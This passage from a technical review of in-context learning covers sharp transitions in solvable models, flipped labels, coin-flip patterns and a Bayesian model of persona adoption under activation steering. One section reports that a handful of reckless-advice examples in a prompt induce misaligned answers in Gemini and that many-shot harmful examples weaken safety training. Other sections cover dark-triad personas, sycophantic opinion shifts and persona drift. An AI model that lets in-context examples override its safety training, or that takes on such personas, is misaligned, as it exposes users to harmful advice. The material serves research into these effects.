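### Sparsity and symmetry

Some problems have an even sharper transition, with no useful learning at all before the threshold. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, connect this "all-or-nothing" behavior to in-context learning. Their example is sparse linear regression, in which each label is the sum of k unknown inputs out of s, plus noise of variance σ². The threshold is

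N* = 2k·log(s/k) / log(1 + k/σ²)

With 10,000 inputs, of which 50 matter, and a noise variance of 0.5, N* is about 115 examples. The theorem again applies in the limit where s grows, k stays below roughly √s, and the noise is small compared with k. With fewer than N* examples, no method can reliably tell the labels from pure noise of the same variance, so an ideal learner predicts no better than if it ignored the inputs. With more than N*, some method can detect the pattern with near certainty.

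The formula comes from counting information, as in the perceptron. Choosing k inputs out of s takes about k·log(s/k) nats, and one noisy label can supply at most ½·log(1 + k/σ²) nats. N* is the first quantity divided by the second. In sparse regression, every label before the threshold supplies close to the maximum because the learner can't yet predict anything, whereas the perceptron's early labels become partly predictable and so carry less than a full bit.

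Li and colleagues prove these results for a model that samples from the correct probability distribution, which a trained transformer only approximates. In their experiments with language models, they looked for the moments when a written solution goes wrong and did not vary the number of examples in the prompt.

A symmetry can have a similar effect. Barbier and colleagues study a classifier with binary weights that outputs +1 when the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction, and −1 otherwise. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves all labels unchanged, so the examples don't favor either sign for any single weight. When the two labels are equally common, the best possible error stays at chance until there is one example per weight, then drops to zero. The drop can't come earlier because each label provides at most one bit and each weight takes one bit to specify. Message passing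 needs 1.566 examples per weight, and a neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, from far more data.

Symmetry can also delay learning when the weights are continuous. If a learner is given only the absolute value of each weighted sum, message passing does no better than guessing until the number of examples reaches half the number of weights. A prompt can therefore contain useful information well before a practical learner begins to improve.

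### A solvable model of attention

The results above describe ideal learners or general algorithms. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analyze a component of transformers directly. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so each earlier position contributes in direct proportion to its score. The task is ordinary linear regression:

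y = x·w + noise

Here x is a vector of d random numbers, and w is a hidden vector that stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts. The noise has variance ρ, and the signal x·w has variance 1.

In their simplified model, the prediction for a new input x' is essentially

ŷ = x'·Γ·(average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt)

The average points roughly along w, because inputs that line up with w tend to have large labels. Training determines only the matrix Γ (and a minor extra term), so Lu and colleagues can solve for it exactly. They take the limit in which d grows with three ratios held constant:

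- N/d, the number of examples in a prompt per dimension
- k/d, the number of different vectors w in the training data per dimension
- n/d², the number of training prompts divided by d², which is roughly the number of entries in Γ

They emphasize the transition in the second ratio, k/d. When the prompts are very long and the training set is very large, the gap between the model's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks falls linearly to zero as k/d rises to 1, and stays at zero beyond that. A natural explanation is that fewer than d training vectors leave some directions that no training task uses. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, support this by showing that the transition moves to k/d = 1/2 if the training tasks occupy only half of the dimensions.

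Lu and colleagues wanted to explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found in full transformers. Their theory reproduces the change from memorizing to generalizing, but probably not the number of training tasks at which it occurs. Raventós and colleagues needed over 16,000 training tasks for prompts of only 16 examples. The theory's threshold, k = d, would be far lower in any problem that 16 examples can nearly solve.

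The other sharp feature also occurs in training. If the model is fitted without regularization (a penalty on large entries of Γ), its error on new prompts becomes infinite at n/d² = 1, where there are just enough training prompts to fit Γ exactly. Lu and colleagues also found a peak in full transformers, and its location moved in proportion to d². In two later analyses of similar models, *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (2026) and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the sharp changes also occur as the amount of training data varies.

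### Is there a threshold in context length?

The best possible learner for this regression task does have a sharp transition, but only when the labels have no noise. In that case, d examples give d equations, which is just enough to solve for the d unknown numbers in w. The table shows the average squared error beyond the noise, where 1 is the error of always predicting zero. The linear-attention column assumes that the model was trained on unlimited data, with prompts of the same length as those in the test.

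| Examples per dimension | Best possible, no noise | Best possible, ρ = 0.01 | Linear attention, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The first column has a kink at one example per dimension. Noise with only 1% of the signal's variance turns it into a smooth bend, even in the infinite limit. Linear attention has no bend at all. Its error beyond the noise, for α examples per dimension, is

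(1 + ρ) / (1 + ρ + α)

Averaging yᵢxᵢ is only a first step toward solving the equations. Random overlaps between the inputs add an error that shrinks as 1/α but does not disappear when there are enough equations. The kink therefore depends on both the learner's algorithm and the information in the prompt.

Lu and colleagues also find settings in which longer prompts make the error worse. In their calculation, however, the training prompts lengthen together with the test prompts, so each point on the curve belongs to a different trained model. Letey and colleagues separate the two and show that once training is over, the error always falls as the test prompt grows. Test length enters their formula only as a factor 1/α_test. For a model trained with plentiful data at two examples per dimension and ρ = 0.01, the error beyond the noise is about

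0.11 + 0.45/α_test

This curve is steepest at the start and flattens steadily, with no jump or kink, so in this theory a fixed model has no threshold in context length.

### Correlated examples and effective context length

These models assume that the examples are independent of one another, which is rarely true of text. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, extend the theory to prompts in which nearby inputs resemble each other. If the final question is independent of the examples, a prompt of N correlated examples gives the same error as a shorter prompt of independent ones:

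N_eff = N·(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

k₂ is the sum of the squared correlations between an example and every example in the prompt, itself included, averaged over all examples. It equals 1 when the examples are independent. If the correlation between examples falls off as exp(−distance/5), neighbors have a correlation of 0.82 and k₂ is about 5.1. With ρ = 0.01, 500 such examples are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

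Correlation of this kind stretches the error curve along the context axis without changing its shape. It would not create a threshold, but if the same correction applied to a threshold with another cause, it could move that threshold by a large factor. Experimenters would need to allow for this when comparing transition points between prompts with different amounts of repetition.

The error falls when the question itself resembles recent examples. The reduction was modest with linear attention and much larger with softmax attention, which can give more weight to the most relevant examples. The theory also fails when the correlations extend over a large share of the prompt, because adding text then hardly increases the number of effectively independent examples. Long documents on one subject may well have such long-range correlations.

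### Which tasks should have a sharp threshold

A finite list of possible answers is not enough for a phase transition. If a model must recognize one of a fixed number of tasks, as with the Markov chains in the small transformers, the evidence accumulates over a fixed number of examples. The change may be quick, but no system size grows to make it sharper. In the perceptron, the number of candidates doubles with each added weight, so the threshold moves to larger N. The crossover in a single prompt stays about 11 examples wide, so it narrows relative to the threshold.

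Each example must also depend on many unknowns at once. Suppose every input to the binary perceptron had only one nonzero entry. Each label would then reveal one weight completely, and the learner would collect the weights one by one. The error after α examples per weight would be

½·exp(−α)

This curve is smooth, although the weights are as discrete as before. The original perceptron has a jump because each label depends on all the weights at once, so partial knowledge of them is of limited use until the examples rule out the last wrong candidates.

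Graph tracing looks more like the one-entry version. Each step of a walk reveals one link, and knowing that "apple" is next to "sand" helps predict the word after "apple" whatever the rest of the graph is. These solvable models therefore suggest that accuracy rises gradually, unless the language model starts to use constraints that involve the whole graph, such as the fact that it is a grid. A jump would be more likely in a task where every example depends on many hidden yes-or-no choices, such as a secret rule that combines twenty features of a sentence.

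The solvable models leave out much of what happens in a large language model. The ideal learners start with the correct prior and treat all candidates equally, whereas a language model may have a strong preference from training that the examples must overcome. The linear-attention theory has one layer and no softmax, and its regression task has no discrete structure. No existing theory combines a realistic transformer with a task that has a sharp transition, so the models can help choose which tasks to test but can't predict how many examples a particular language model will need before it switches.

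## Large models that abandon pretrained labels, patterns and personas

Training gives large language models strong defaults, such as linking the label "positive" with praise, writing coin flips in an irregular order, and answering as a helpful assistant. Examples, arguments and long texts in the prompt can override each of these defaults. It is harder to tell whether the change is abrupt, because many of the studies measured only a few context sizes.

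### Flipped labels

In a flipped-label test, the prompt contains example texts with their labels swapped. For instance, favorable movie reviews are labeled "negative" and critical ones "positive". A model that follows the examples will call a new favorable review negative, while one that keeps to the usual meaning of the words will call it positive.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models from OpenAI and Google prompts with 16 examples per label and varied the share of examples whose labels were flipped. With no flipped labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave the true label 90.3% of the time, averaged over the tasks. With all labels flipped, that fell to 22.5%, so the model was mostly following the examples. Smaller models rarely scored below chance. The paper therefore describes overriding a default as an ability that emerges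 with model size. Because the number of examples per label stayed fixed in this test, the results can't locate a threshold in context size.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. In the cases they plot, the models learned to give the flipped labels clearly more often than chance. But the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and their probabilities leveled off. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt can't fully overcome what a model learned in training. This conclusion goes beyond their data, because they couldn't test more examples than the prompt could hold.

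Their curves are averages over 100 sets of examples, which could hide sudden switches in single prompts. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the labels. If some prompts had switched completely and others not at all, each prediction would be confident and the average entropy would be low. But it stayed high on the plateau, so many single predictions there must have remained divided between the labels.

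Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. The two papers measured different things, and a count of correct answers doesn't change when the usual label becomes less probable but is still the most probable one.

In another experiment, they switched the labeling partway through the prompt. Some prompts had ordinary labels first and flipped ones afterwards, some had the reverse order, and some alternated. Predictions began to adjust as soon as the labeling changed. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models leaned toward whichever labeling had come last. Hysteresis would have biased them toward the labeling that came first.

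### What newer models do with flipped labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples. It claims that these models cannot flip their labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every test. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one at once, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

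The accuracy figures are more informative. On a task with two labels, every answer that doesn't match the true label matches the flipped one. For movie reviews from a dataset called SST-2, this gives the following share of flipped answers:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
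| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only the first model clearly follows the flipped labels after eight examples. In the others, the default has weakened or partly disappeared, and most of the shares were still rising when the test ended. The first model's share rose by 8.5 points per example between 2 and 4 examples and by 7.3 between 4 and 8. This rise is nearly linear, although it would seem to speed up on a logarithmic axis. Four context sizes are too few to rule out a sudden step between the fourth and eighth examples.

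Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, seems to strengthen its reliance on the pretrained meanings of labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that when all the example labels were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models against the original labels could fall to 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing. In Krishna Kumar's data, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B gave more flipped answers after eight examples than its instruction-tuned version did on four of the five two-label tasks. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although this training included no flipped labels.

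Models can learn flipped labels without attention heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also tested Mamba2, which has no attention, and Zamba2, which combines attention with another mechanism. All the models learned flipped labels on tasks that test understanding of a text, and their learning curves had similar shapes. Mamba2 has only about 1.3 billion parameters and Zamba2 about 1.2 billion, so this is further evidence against a strict minimum size.

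Models follow swapped labels less well on some tasks than on others. One of the harder tasks is to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model did very badly on this task when the prompt swapped "yes" and "no", and much better after fine-tuning.

Longer prompts show more of the curve. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) extended prompting to hundreds or thousands of examples, and included a test with flipped labels for sentences from financial news. In their later work on personas, Bigelow and colleagues repeated this test and measured the probability of the flipped label directly. The smooth log-odds formula they had fitted to personas also predicted these results, with a correlation of 0.96 on data left out of the fitting. The model needed many more examples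 to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. The fit favors a crossover, but a high correlation is weak evidence against a sharp step, because a steep S-shaped curve is close to a step almost everywhere.

### Coin flips that turn into a pattern

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) makes this area's most explicit claim of a sudden change. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models a list of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The models continued with irregular flips when they had little context, but repeated the pattern when they had more.

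The models' irregular flips avoided long runs of one side, as people's do when they make up coin flips, so they weren't truly random. This default is a habit learned in training, like the default with labels.

Bigelow and colleagues measured the total probability of all six-flip continuations that fit the pattern. Only 3 of the 64 possible continuations do, because a pattern of three flips can start at three different points. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914, this probability was low in short contexts, then rose steeply to nearly one. With longer patterns, the curve for text-davinci-003 was smoother and did not get close to one.

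Some of this steepness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, since all six flips must be right. A second test avoids this problem because it requires only a one-word answer on whether a random process or a non-random algorithm produced the flips. For nine patterns, GPT-3.5 was at first highly confident that the process was random. Beyond a certain length, it rapidly became confident of the opposite, though that length differed between patterns. Tulu 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Each curve follows one growing sequence, so averaging over prompts can't have smoothed or distorted it.

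Averaging over hypotheses can produce a steep S-shaped curve, although Bigelow and colleagues argue that it would make a model's predictions change steadily. They therefore take the S-shape as evidence that the model selects one hypothesis at a time. A predictor that averages over only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a fixed repeating pattern, is a counterexample. Each observed flip has a probability of one half if the coin is fair and one if the pattern holds, so every flip doubles the odds of the pattern. If these odds start at 1 to 1,000, the two hypotheses become equally probable after about 10 flips. The probability of the pattern rises from 10% to 90% over about 6 flips and is almost flat before and after.

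The width of the rise could therefore distinguish the two explanations better than its shape. A model that selected one hypothesis would switch at a single flip, while one that averaged hypotheses would take at least a few flips.

### Misaligned answers after a few examples

Changes in behavior can also be much broader than a switch in labels or patterns. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behavior also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that examples in a prompt can cause it too.

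In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless advice, about either finance or extreme sports, into prompts for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview. They then asked 64 questions, most on other subjects. Another model rated each answer for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

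The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the prompt presented the advice as documents to consult, and was about 30 percentage points higher when it presented the same advice as example answers. People who checked a sample of the answers without knowing which kind of prompt had produced them found a similar gap.

The gap depended heavily on which examples were used. Across ten sets of eight examples, it ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. A curve over context size based on only one set could therefore be misleading.

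Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples. For finance, the gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts because Gemini refused more often. The later examples seem to have helped the model recognize the advice as harmful. Since the effect was already strong with two examples, it doesn't resemble a threshold that a model crosses once it has seen enough. In general, though, many examples of unwanted behavior in a prompt can weaken the effect of a model's safety training.

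The effect was weaker or absent in several other models. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 points for examples that stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gaps. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, because most of them refused or became incoherent.

### Opinions that change through debate, conversation and reading

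A prompt can change a model's stated opinions without containing any examples of the new answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the reading test, a model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures and answered survey questions on political issues. The table shows how many answers changed:

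| Model | After ten rounds of debate | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% |

These figures include changes in either direction. GPT-5's answers moved a net 7.2 points toward conservative positions after conservative texts, and only 1.4 points toward progressive positions after progressive ones. Many of the changes must have canceled out, and some may have been ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

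The debate results compare only two points, before the debate and after ten rounds. In a separate test in which one model tried to persuade another, Geng and colleagues measured GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at several points between 2 and 10 rounds. The models' stated opinions changed early and then held fairly steady, but their actions, measured by which tool they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. A threshold measured from a model's stated opinions may therefore not apply to its actions.

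The reading experiments used 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of text. The shift generally grew with length for conservative texts, but for progressive texts it either appeared early or didn't appear. Three widely spaced lengths are too few to locate a threshold, and a steady rise would fit the conservative results as well as an abrupt one.

It is also unclear which parts of a text count as evidence. When the researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, compared with 90% for the full texts. The test used only three texts and ten questions. If the result holds up, the general slant of a text matters more than its specific arguments, and the number of tokens is only a rough measure of how much evidence the model has read.

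Conversations allow finer measurements because researchers can check every turn. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) follows 289 five-turn conversations across ten models. When the simulated user argued for one side, the model went from not agreeing to agreeing in 44.0% of cases. Models typically started balanced and moved toward the user's side. When the user raised the issue indirectly, models agreed with the user from the first turn, which left little room for a later change.

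A model's persona can drift as well. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this drift in three open models along a direction in their activations that separates the usual assistant persona from other roles. In conversations about philosophy and therapy, the models often moved away from the assistant persona as the conversation went on. They were generally stable in coding conversations and moved back toward the assistant persona in some writing conversations, so the length of a conversation is not enough to cause the drift.

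### Strength of the default, consistency of the examples and kind of output

The studies differ widely in how well they could detect a threshold:

| Test | Context sizes measured | Could it locate a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, Jerry Wei and colleagues | one (16 examples per label) | no |
| Flipped labels, Kossen and colleagues | every number of examples up to the input limit | yes, in the average |
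| Flipped labels, Krishna Kumar | 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples | only roughly |
| Coin flips, Bigelow and colleagues | many lengths of the same sequence | yes |
| Misalignment, main test of Liu and colleagues | two (none and eight examples) | no |
| Debate, Geng and colleagues | two (before and after ten rounds) | no |
| Reading, Geng and colleagues | three (5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens) | no |
| Five-turn conversations | every turn | only to the nearest turn |

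A stronger default generally takes more context to override. Kossen and colleagues also tested the labels A and B, which aren't normally associated with praise or criticism. The models learned these more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for praise. A default can also persist inside the model after its predictions have changed, as the calendar order did in the experiment with scrambled weekdays.

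If a default only sets the initial log-odds, a stronger default should delay the change without preventing it. The plateau for flipped labels seems to contradict this, since the models stopped gaining confidence. But if each example adds less evidence than the last, the log-odds can keep rising too slowly to notice before the prompt is full. Testing the same flipped labels in models with much longer context windows would help decide between these explanations.

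Models should change faster when the examples are consistent. Every flip in a repeating pattern supports the same hypothesis, while many sentences in a political book are irrelevant to a given question. Jerry Wei and colleagues varied consistency by changing the share of flipped labels, but only at one context size. Suppose each flipped example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and each ordinary one subtracts the same amount. With a share f of flipped examples, the total after N examples is proportional to (2f − 1)N. A prompt with 75% flipped labels should then need twice as many examples as one with 100%, and a prompt with 50% should never produce the change. Measuring several shares at many context sizes would test this.

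The kind of output affects how sharp a change appears. For labels and the question about coin flips, researchers can read the probability of a single word. In studies of misalignment and opinion, they usually sort whole answers into categories. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an answer whose alignment score falls from 31 to 29 now counts as misaligned, and a gradual loss of balance over five turns can appear as one step from "neutral" to "agree". When a closed model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can sample many answers at each context size and report the full distribution of scores.

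## Bayesian evidence accumulation and the predicted crossover point

If a model's default from training sets the initial log-odds and each example in the prompt adds to them, it should be possible to calculate how many examples make the model switch. Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula for this number for their persona experiments. The formula also covers activation steering, which they treat as a change in the initial log-odds.

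### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let c be the hypothesis that a certain persona is answering the questions, and c′ the hypothesis that it isn't. Bigelow and colleagues call the probability of c the model's belief in the persona. After a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of c = ln[p(c)/p(c′)] + ln[p(x|c)/p(x|c′)]

The first term is the belief before any examples. The second is the evidence from the prompt.

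Bigelow and colleagues model the evidence with a rule from research on how people learn concepts, in which a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every label it fails to predict. All N examples in their prompts match the persona, so c loses nothing, while c′ loses that amount N times. The evidence for the persona is therefore proportional to N.

Language models seem to gain less from each further example, so the formula multiplies the evidence by N^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Wurgaft and colleagues had used the same kind of discount for training steps. Writing b for the initial log-odds and γ for the strength of the evidence gives

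log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

With α = 0, every example counts equally. With α = 0.5, the hundredth example adds only a twentieth as much as the first. The logistic function then turns the log-odds into the probability of the persona's answer. (One intermediate formula in the paper has its signs reversed. The version here follows the paper's definition of the odds and its final model.)

### Steering as a shift of the prior

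To build a steering vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on questions that were each followed by an answer and recorded its activations at the last token. They averaged the activations for answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. During a test, they multiplied this vector by a number m and added it to the activations at a single layer. A negative m steers the model away from the persona.

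The formula for steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the activation vector is a sum of directions, one per concept and nearly at right angles to one another, and that a simple linear readout can recover how strongly each concept is present. If the log-odds of the persona depend linearly on the amount of its direction in the vector, adding m more units raises them by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the prompt contains:

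log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant a measures how strongly the model responds to the vector. The crossover point N* is where the log-odds equal zero:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the persona's answer is more probable before any examples, so there is no crossover.

Calling the effect of steering a change of prior is partly a choice of words, because a constant added to the log-odds has the same effect whether we count it as prior belief or as one extra piece of evidence. Experiments can refute the claim that the effect is additive, meaning that steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every context size and doesn't change how much each example counts.

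### A crossover at 36 examples

Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log-odds are −6 + √N. The last two columns show the effect of steering that adds 2 to the log-odds or subtracts 2:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Steered by +2 | Steered by −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
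| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

Steering toward the persona lowers the crossover point N* from 36 examples to 16, while equally strong steering away from it raises N* to 64. The second shift is larger (28 examples versus 20) because each later example adds less to the log-odds, so more examples are needed to make up the same difference.

The table also shows how a steadily slowing process can look like a sudden one, because the evidence accumulates fastest at the start, when it barely affects the output. The first example adds 1 to the log-odds but raises the probability by only 0.4 percentage points, while the 36th adds only 0.08 to the log-odds and raises the probability by 2.1 points.

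### Why a stronger default gives a relatively sharper switch

When every example counts equally (α = 0), the log-odds are b + γN and cross zero at N* = |b|/γ. The rise from 10% to 90% covers 4.39 units of log-odds, from −2.2 to +2.2, so it takes 4.39/γ examples. This width doesn't depend on b. Dividing it by N* gives

relative width = 4.39/|b|

Two models that learn equally fast from each example therefore take the same number of examples to switch, but the one with the stronger default starts later. On a plot that covers its whole curve, its switch looks steeper. With α = 0.5, the relative width is exactly twice as large:

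| Initial log-odds | Relative width, α = 0 | Relative width, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| −6 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| −12 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| −24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

For the repeating coin flips, α = 0. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the initial log-odds are −6.9 and the relative width is 0.64.

This result complicates the search for phase transitions. For α = 0, the probability can be written as

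p = 1 / (1 + exp(−|b|(N/N* − 1)))

which is the formula for a first-order transition in a finite system, with |b| in the place of system size. As |b| grows, the curve approaches a jump at N/N* = 1. An experimenter who found that a switch became relatively sharper in larger models might therefore only have found that larger models have stronger defaults.

The sharpening depends on how the evidence grows. If the log-odds rise as k·ln N, going from 10% to 90% requires the context to grow by a factor of 81^(1/k), however strong the default is. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by comparing the transition's relative width at several steering strengths, since steering changes the starting point without changing the task.

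### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 statements. Three sets describe the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two describe moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each example in a prompt contained a question about whether the model would say a statement, along with the persona's answer, "Yes" or "No". The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements, so a model could not imitate the persona by always agreeing.

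They chose personas that the model was unlikely to adopt unprompted but could imitate almost perfectly within 128 examples. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 25 context sizes, from 0 to 128 examples, and 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four constants (a, b, γ and α) separately for each persona and model.

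They repeated the tests on two other models of similar size. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured values, using only data that they had left out of the fitting:

| Model | All probabilities | Crossover points N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct began to match the personas after only a few examples, and the formula predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The formula did almost as well on the flipped sentiment labels, although that task has three labels instead of two. For traits the model already tended to accept, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. A curve that starts high has less room to vary, which could explain part of the drop.

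Narcissism needed the most examples and responded least to weak steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its examples carry a weaker signal. This would make examples and steering less effective, because both depend on how clearly the model distinguishes the persona from its default.

### What the held-out correlations test

In each round of fitting, the researchers left out about three neighboring steering strengths and predicted the curves there from the remaining ones. This is interpolation, except at the two ends of the range, because the fit included data from the same model and persona at all 25 context sizes, with slightly weaker and slightly stronger steering.

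This still tests additivity, because four constants describe 29 learning curves and the formula would fail if steering changed the curves' shape instead of shifting their log-odds. But the test doesn't show that the formula can predict N* for a new persona or a new model, or from short prompts alone, which is the subject of the next section.

High correlations are also easier to achieve here than they seem. Many of the 725 values lie near 0 or 1, where any S-shaped curve with roughly the right midpoint fits well. For N*, the correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the true values, so it would be perfect even if every prediction were twice the true value. The typical error in N*, measured in examples, would be more informative.

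The yes-or-no format also makes an average probability of 0.5 for the persona's answer ambiguous. It could mean that the two hypotheses are equally probable, that half of the prompts have switched, that the model has lost its default and is guessing, or that it is answering "Yes" to every question. The curves later approach 1, so the last two behaviors can only be temporary, but they might partly explain the measured crossover.

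### More than two hypotheses

Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to two hypotheses as a limitation. The hypothesis c′ covers everything except the target persona, including characters who resemble it.

Suppose a model considers three possibilities: the usual assistant, a merely rude character, and a psychopath. Relative to the assistant, the rude character starts at log-odds of −4 and the psychopath at −6. Each example favors the psychopath over the assistant by 1 nat, but over the rude character by only 0.1. The log-odds of the psychopath against the other two combined then develop as follows:

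| Examples | Log-odds of the psychopath | Most probable character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | assistant |
| 4 | −2.5 | assistant |
| 8 | −1.2 | rude character |
| 20 | 0 | psychopath and rude character equal |
| 40 | 2.0 | psychopath |

The first 4 examples add 3.5 to the log-odds, and the next 16 add only 2.5. The curve flattens even though every example counts in full, because the early examples rule out the assistant and the later ones must distinguish between two similar characters. This effect could account for some of the discount that α describes.

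The model's answers would also change well before its belief does. Between the fourth and fifth examples, the assistant becomes less probable than the other two characters combined. From then on, the model would mostly give answers that fit a psychopath, though the psychopath's probability wouldn't exceed one half until after example 20. A crossover measured from answers therefore shows when the model stopped answering mostly as the assistant, but not which character replaced it. Questions that the other two characters would answer differently would distinguish them.

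### A fitted exponent and averaged curves

The exponent α has a weak theoretical basis. Its derivation assumes that the loss on the next answer falls as a power of N. But once the log-odds are well above zero, the resulting formula implies a loss of roughly exp(−b − γN^(1−α)), which falls faster than any power of N. This contradicts the assumption used to derive α, so α is best read as a description of the data.

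It can also trade off against the other constants. The worked example, −6 + √N, and the straight line −3 + N/12 both cross zero at 36 examples with the same slope, and their probabilities never differ by more than about 5 percentage points. But the initial odds against the persona are about 400 to 1 for the first and 20 to 1 for the second. A learning curve fitted on the probability scale can therefore locate N* well but leave the strength of the default uncertain.

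One way to tell the two versions apart is to measure the log-odds directly at very small N, where they differ most. Another is to use steering, as Bigelow and colleagues did. If α = 0, equal increases in steering strength shift N* by equal numbers of examples. If α = 0.5, each shift is larger than the last, as when N* goes from 16 to 36 to 64. Fitting N* across many steering strengths therefore constrains α better than a single curve can.

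Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. Suppose the log-odds differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. When they are −6 in a typical prompt, the average probability is about 1.4%, because a few prompts are much closer to the crossover. A fit to the averages would give log-odds of −4.2. The crossover stays at 36 examples as long as the spread is symmetric. A fit to averages can therefore give the right N* but underestimate both the strength of the default and the steepness of the switch in a single conversation.

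Bigelow and colleagues liken their model's better fit to averages to findings that groups of people can behave optimally when individuals don't. The comparison doesn't help predict when one particular prompt will change a language model's behavior.

### Where steering and extra examples fail

Steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the concept nonlinearly, that the method may have produced a poor steering vector, or that the models may not represent the concept at all. In the models where steering worked, it worked at one or a few layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was always layer 12 of 32.

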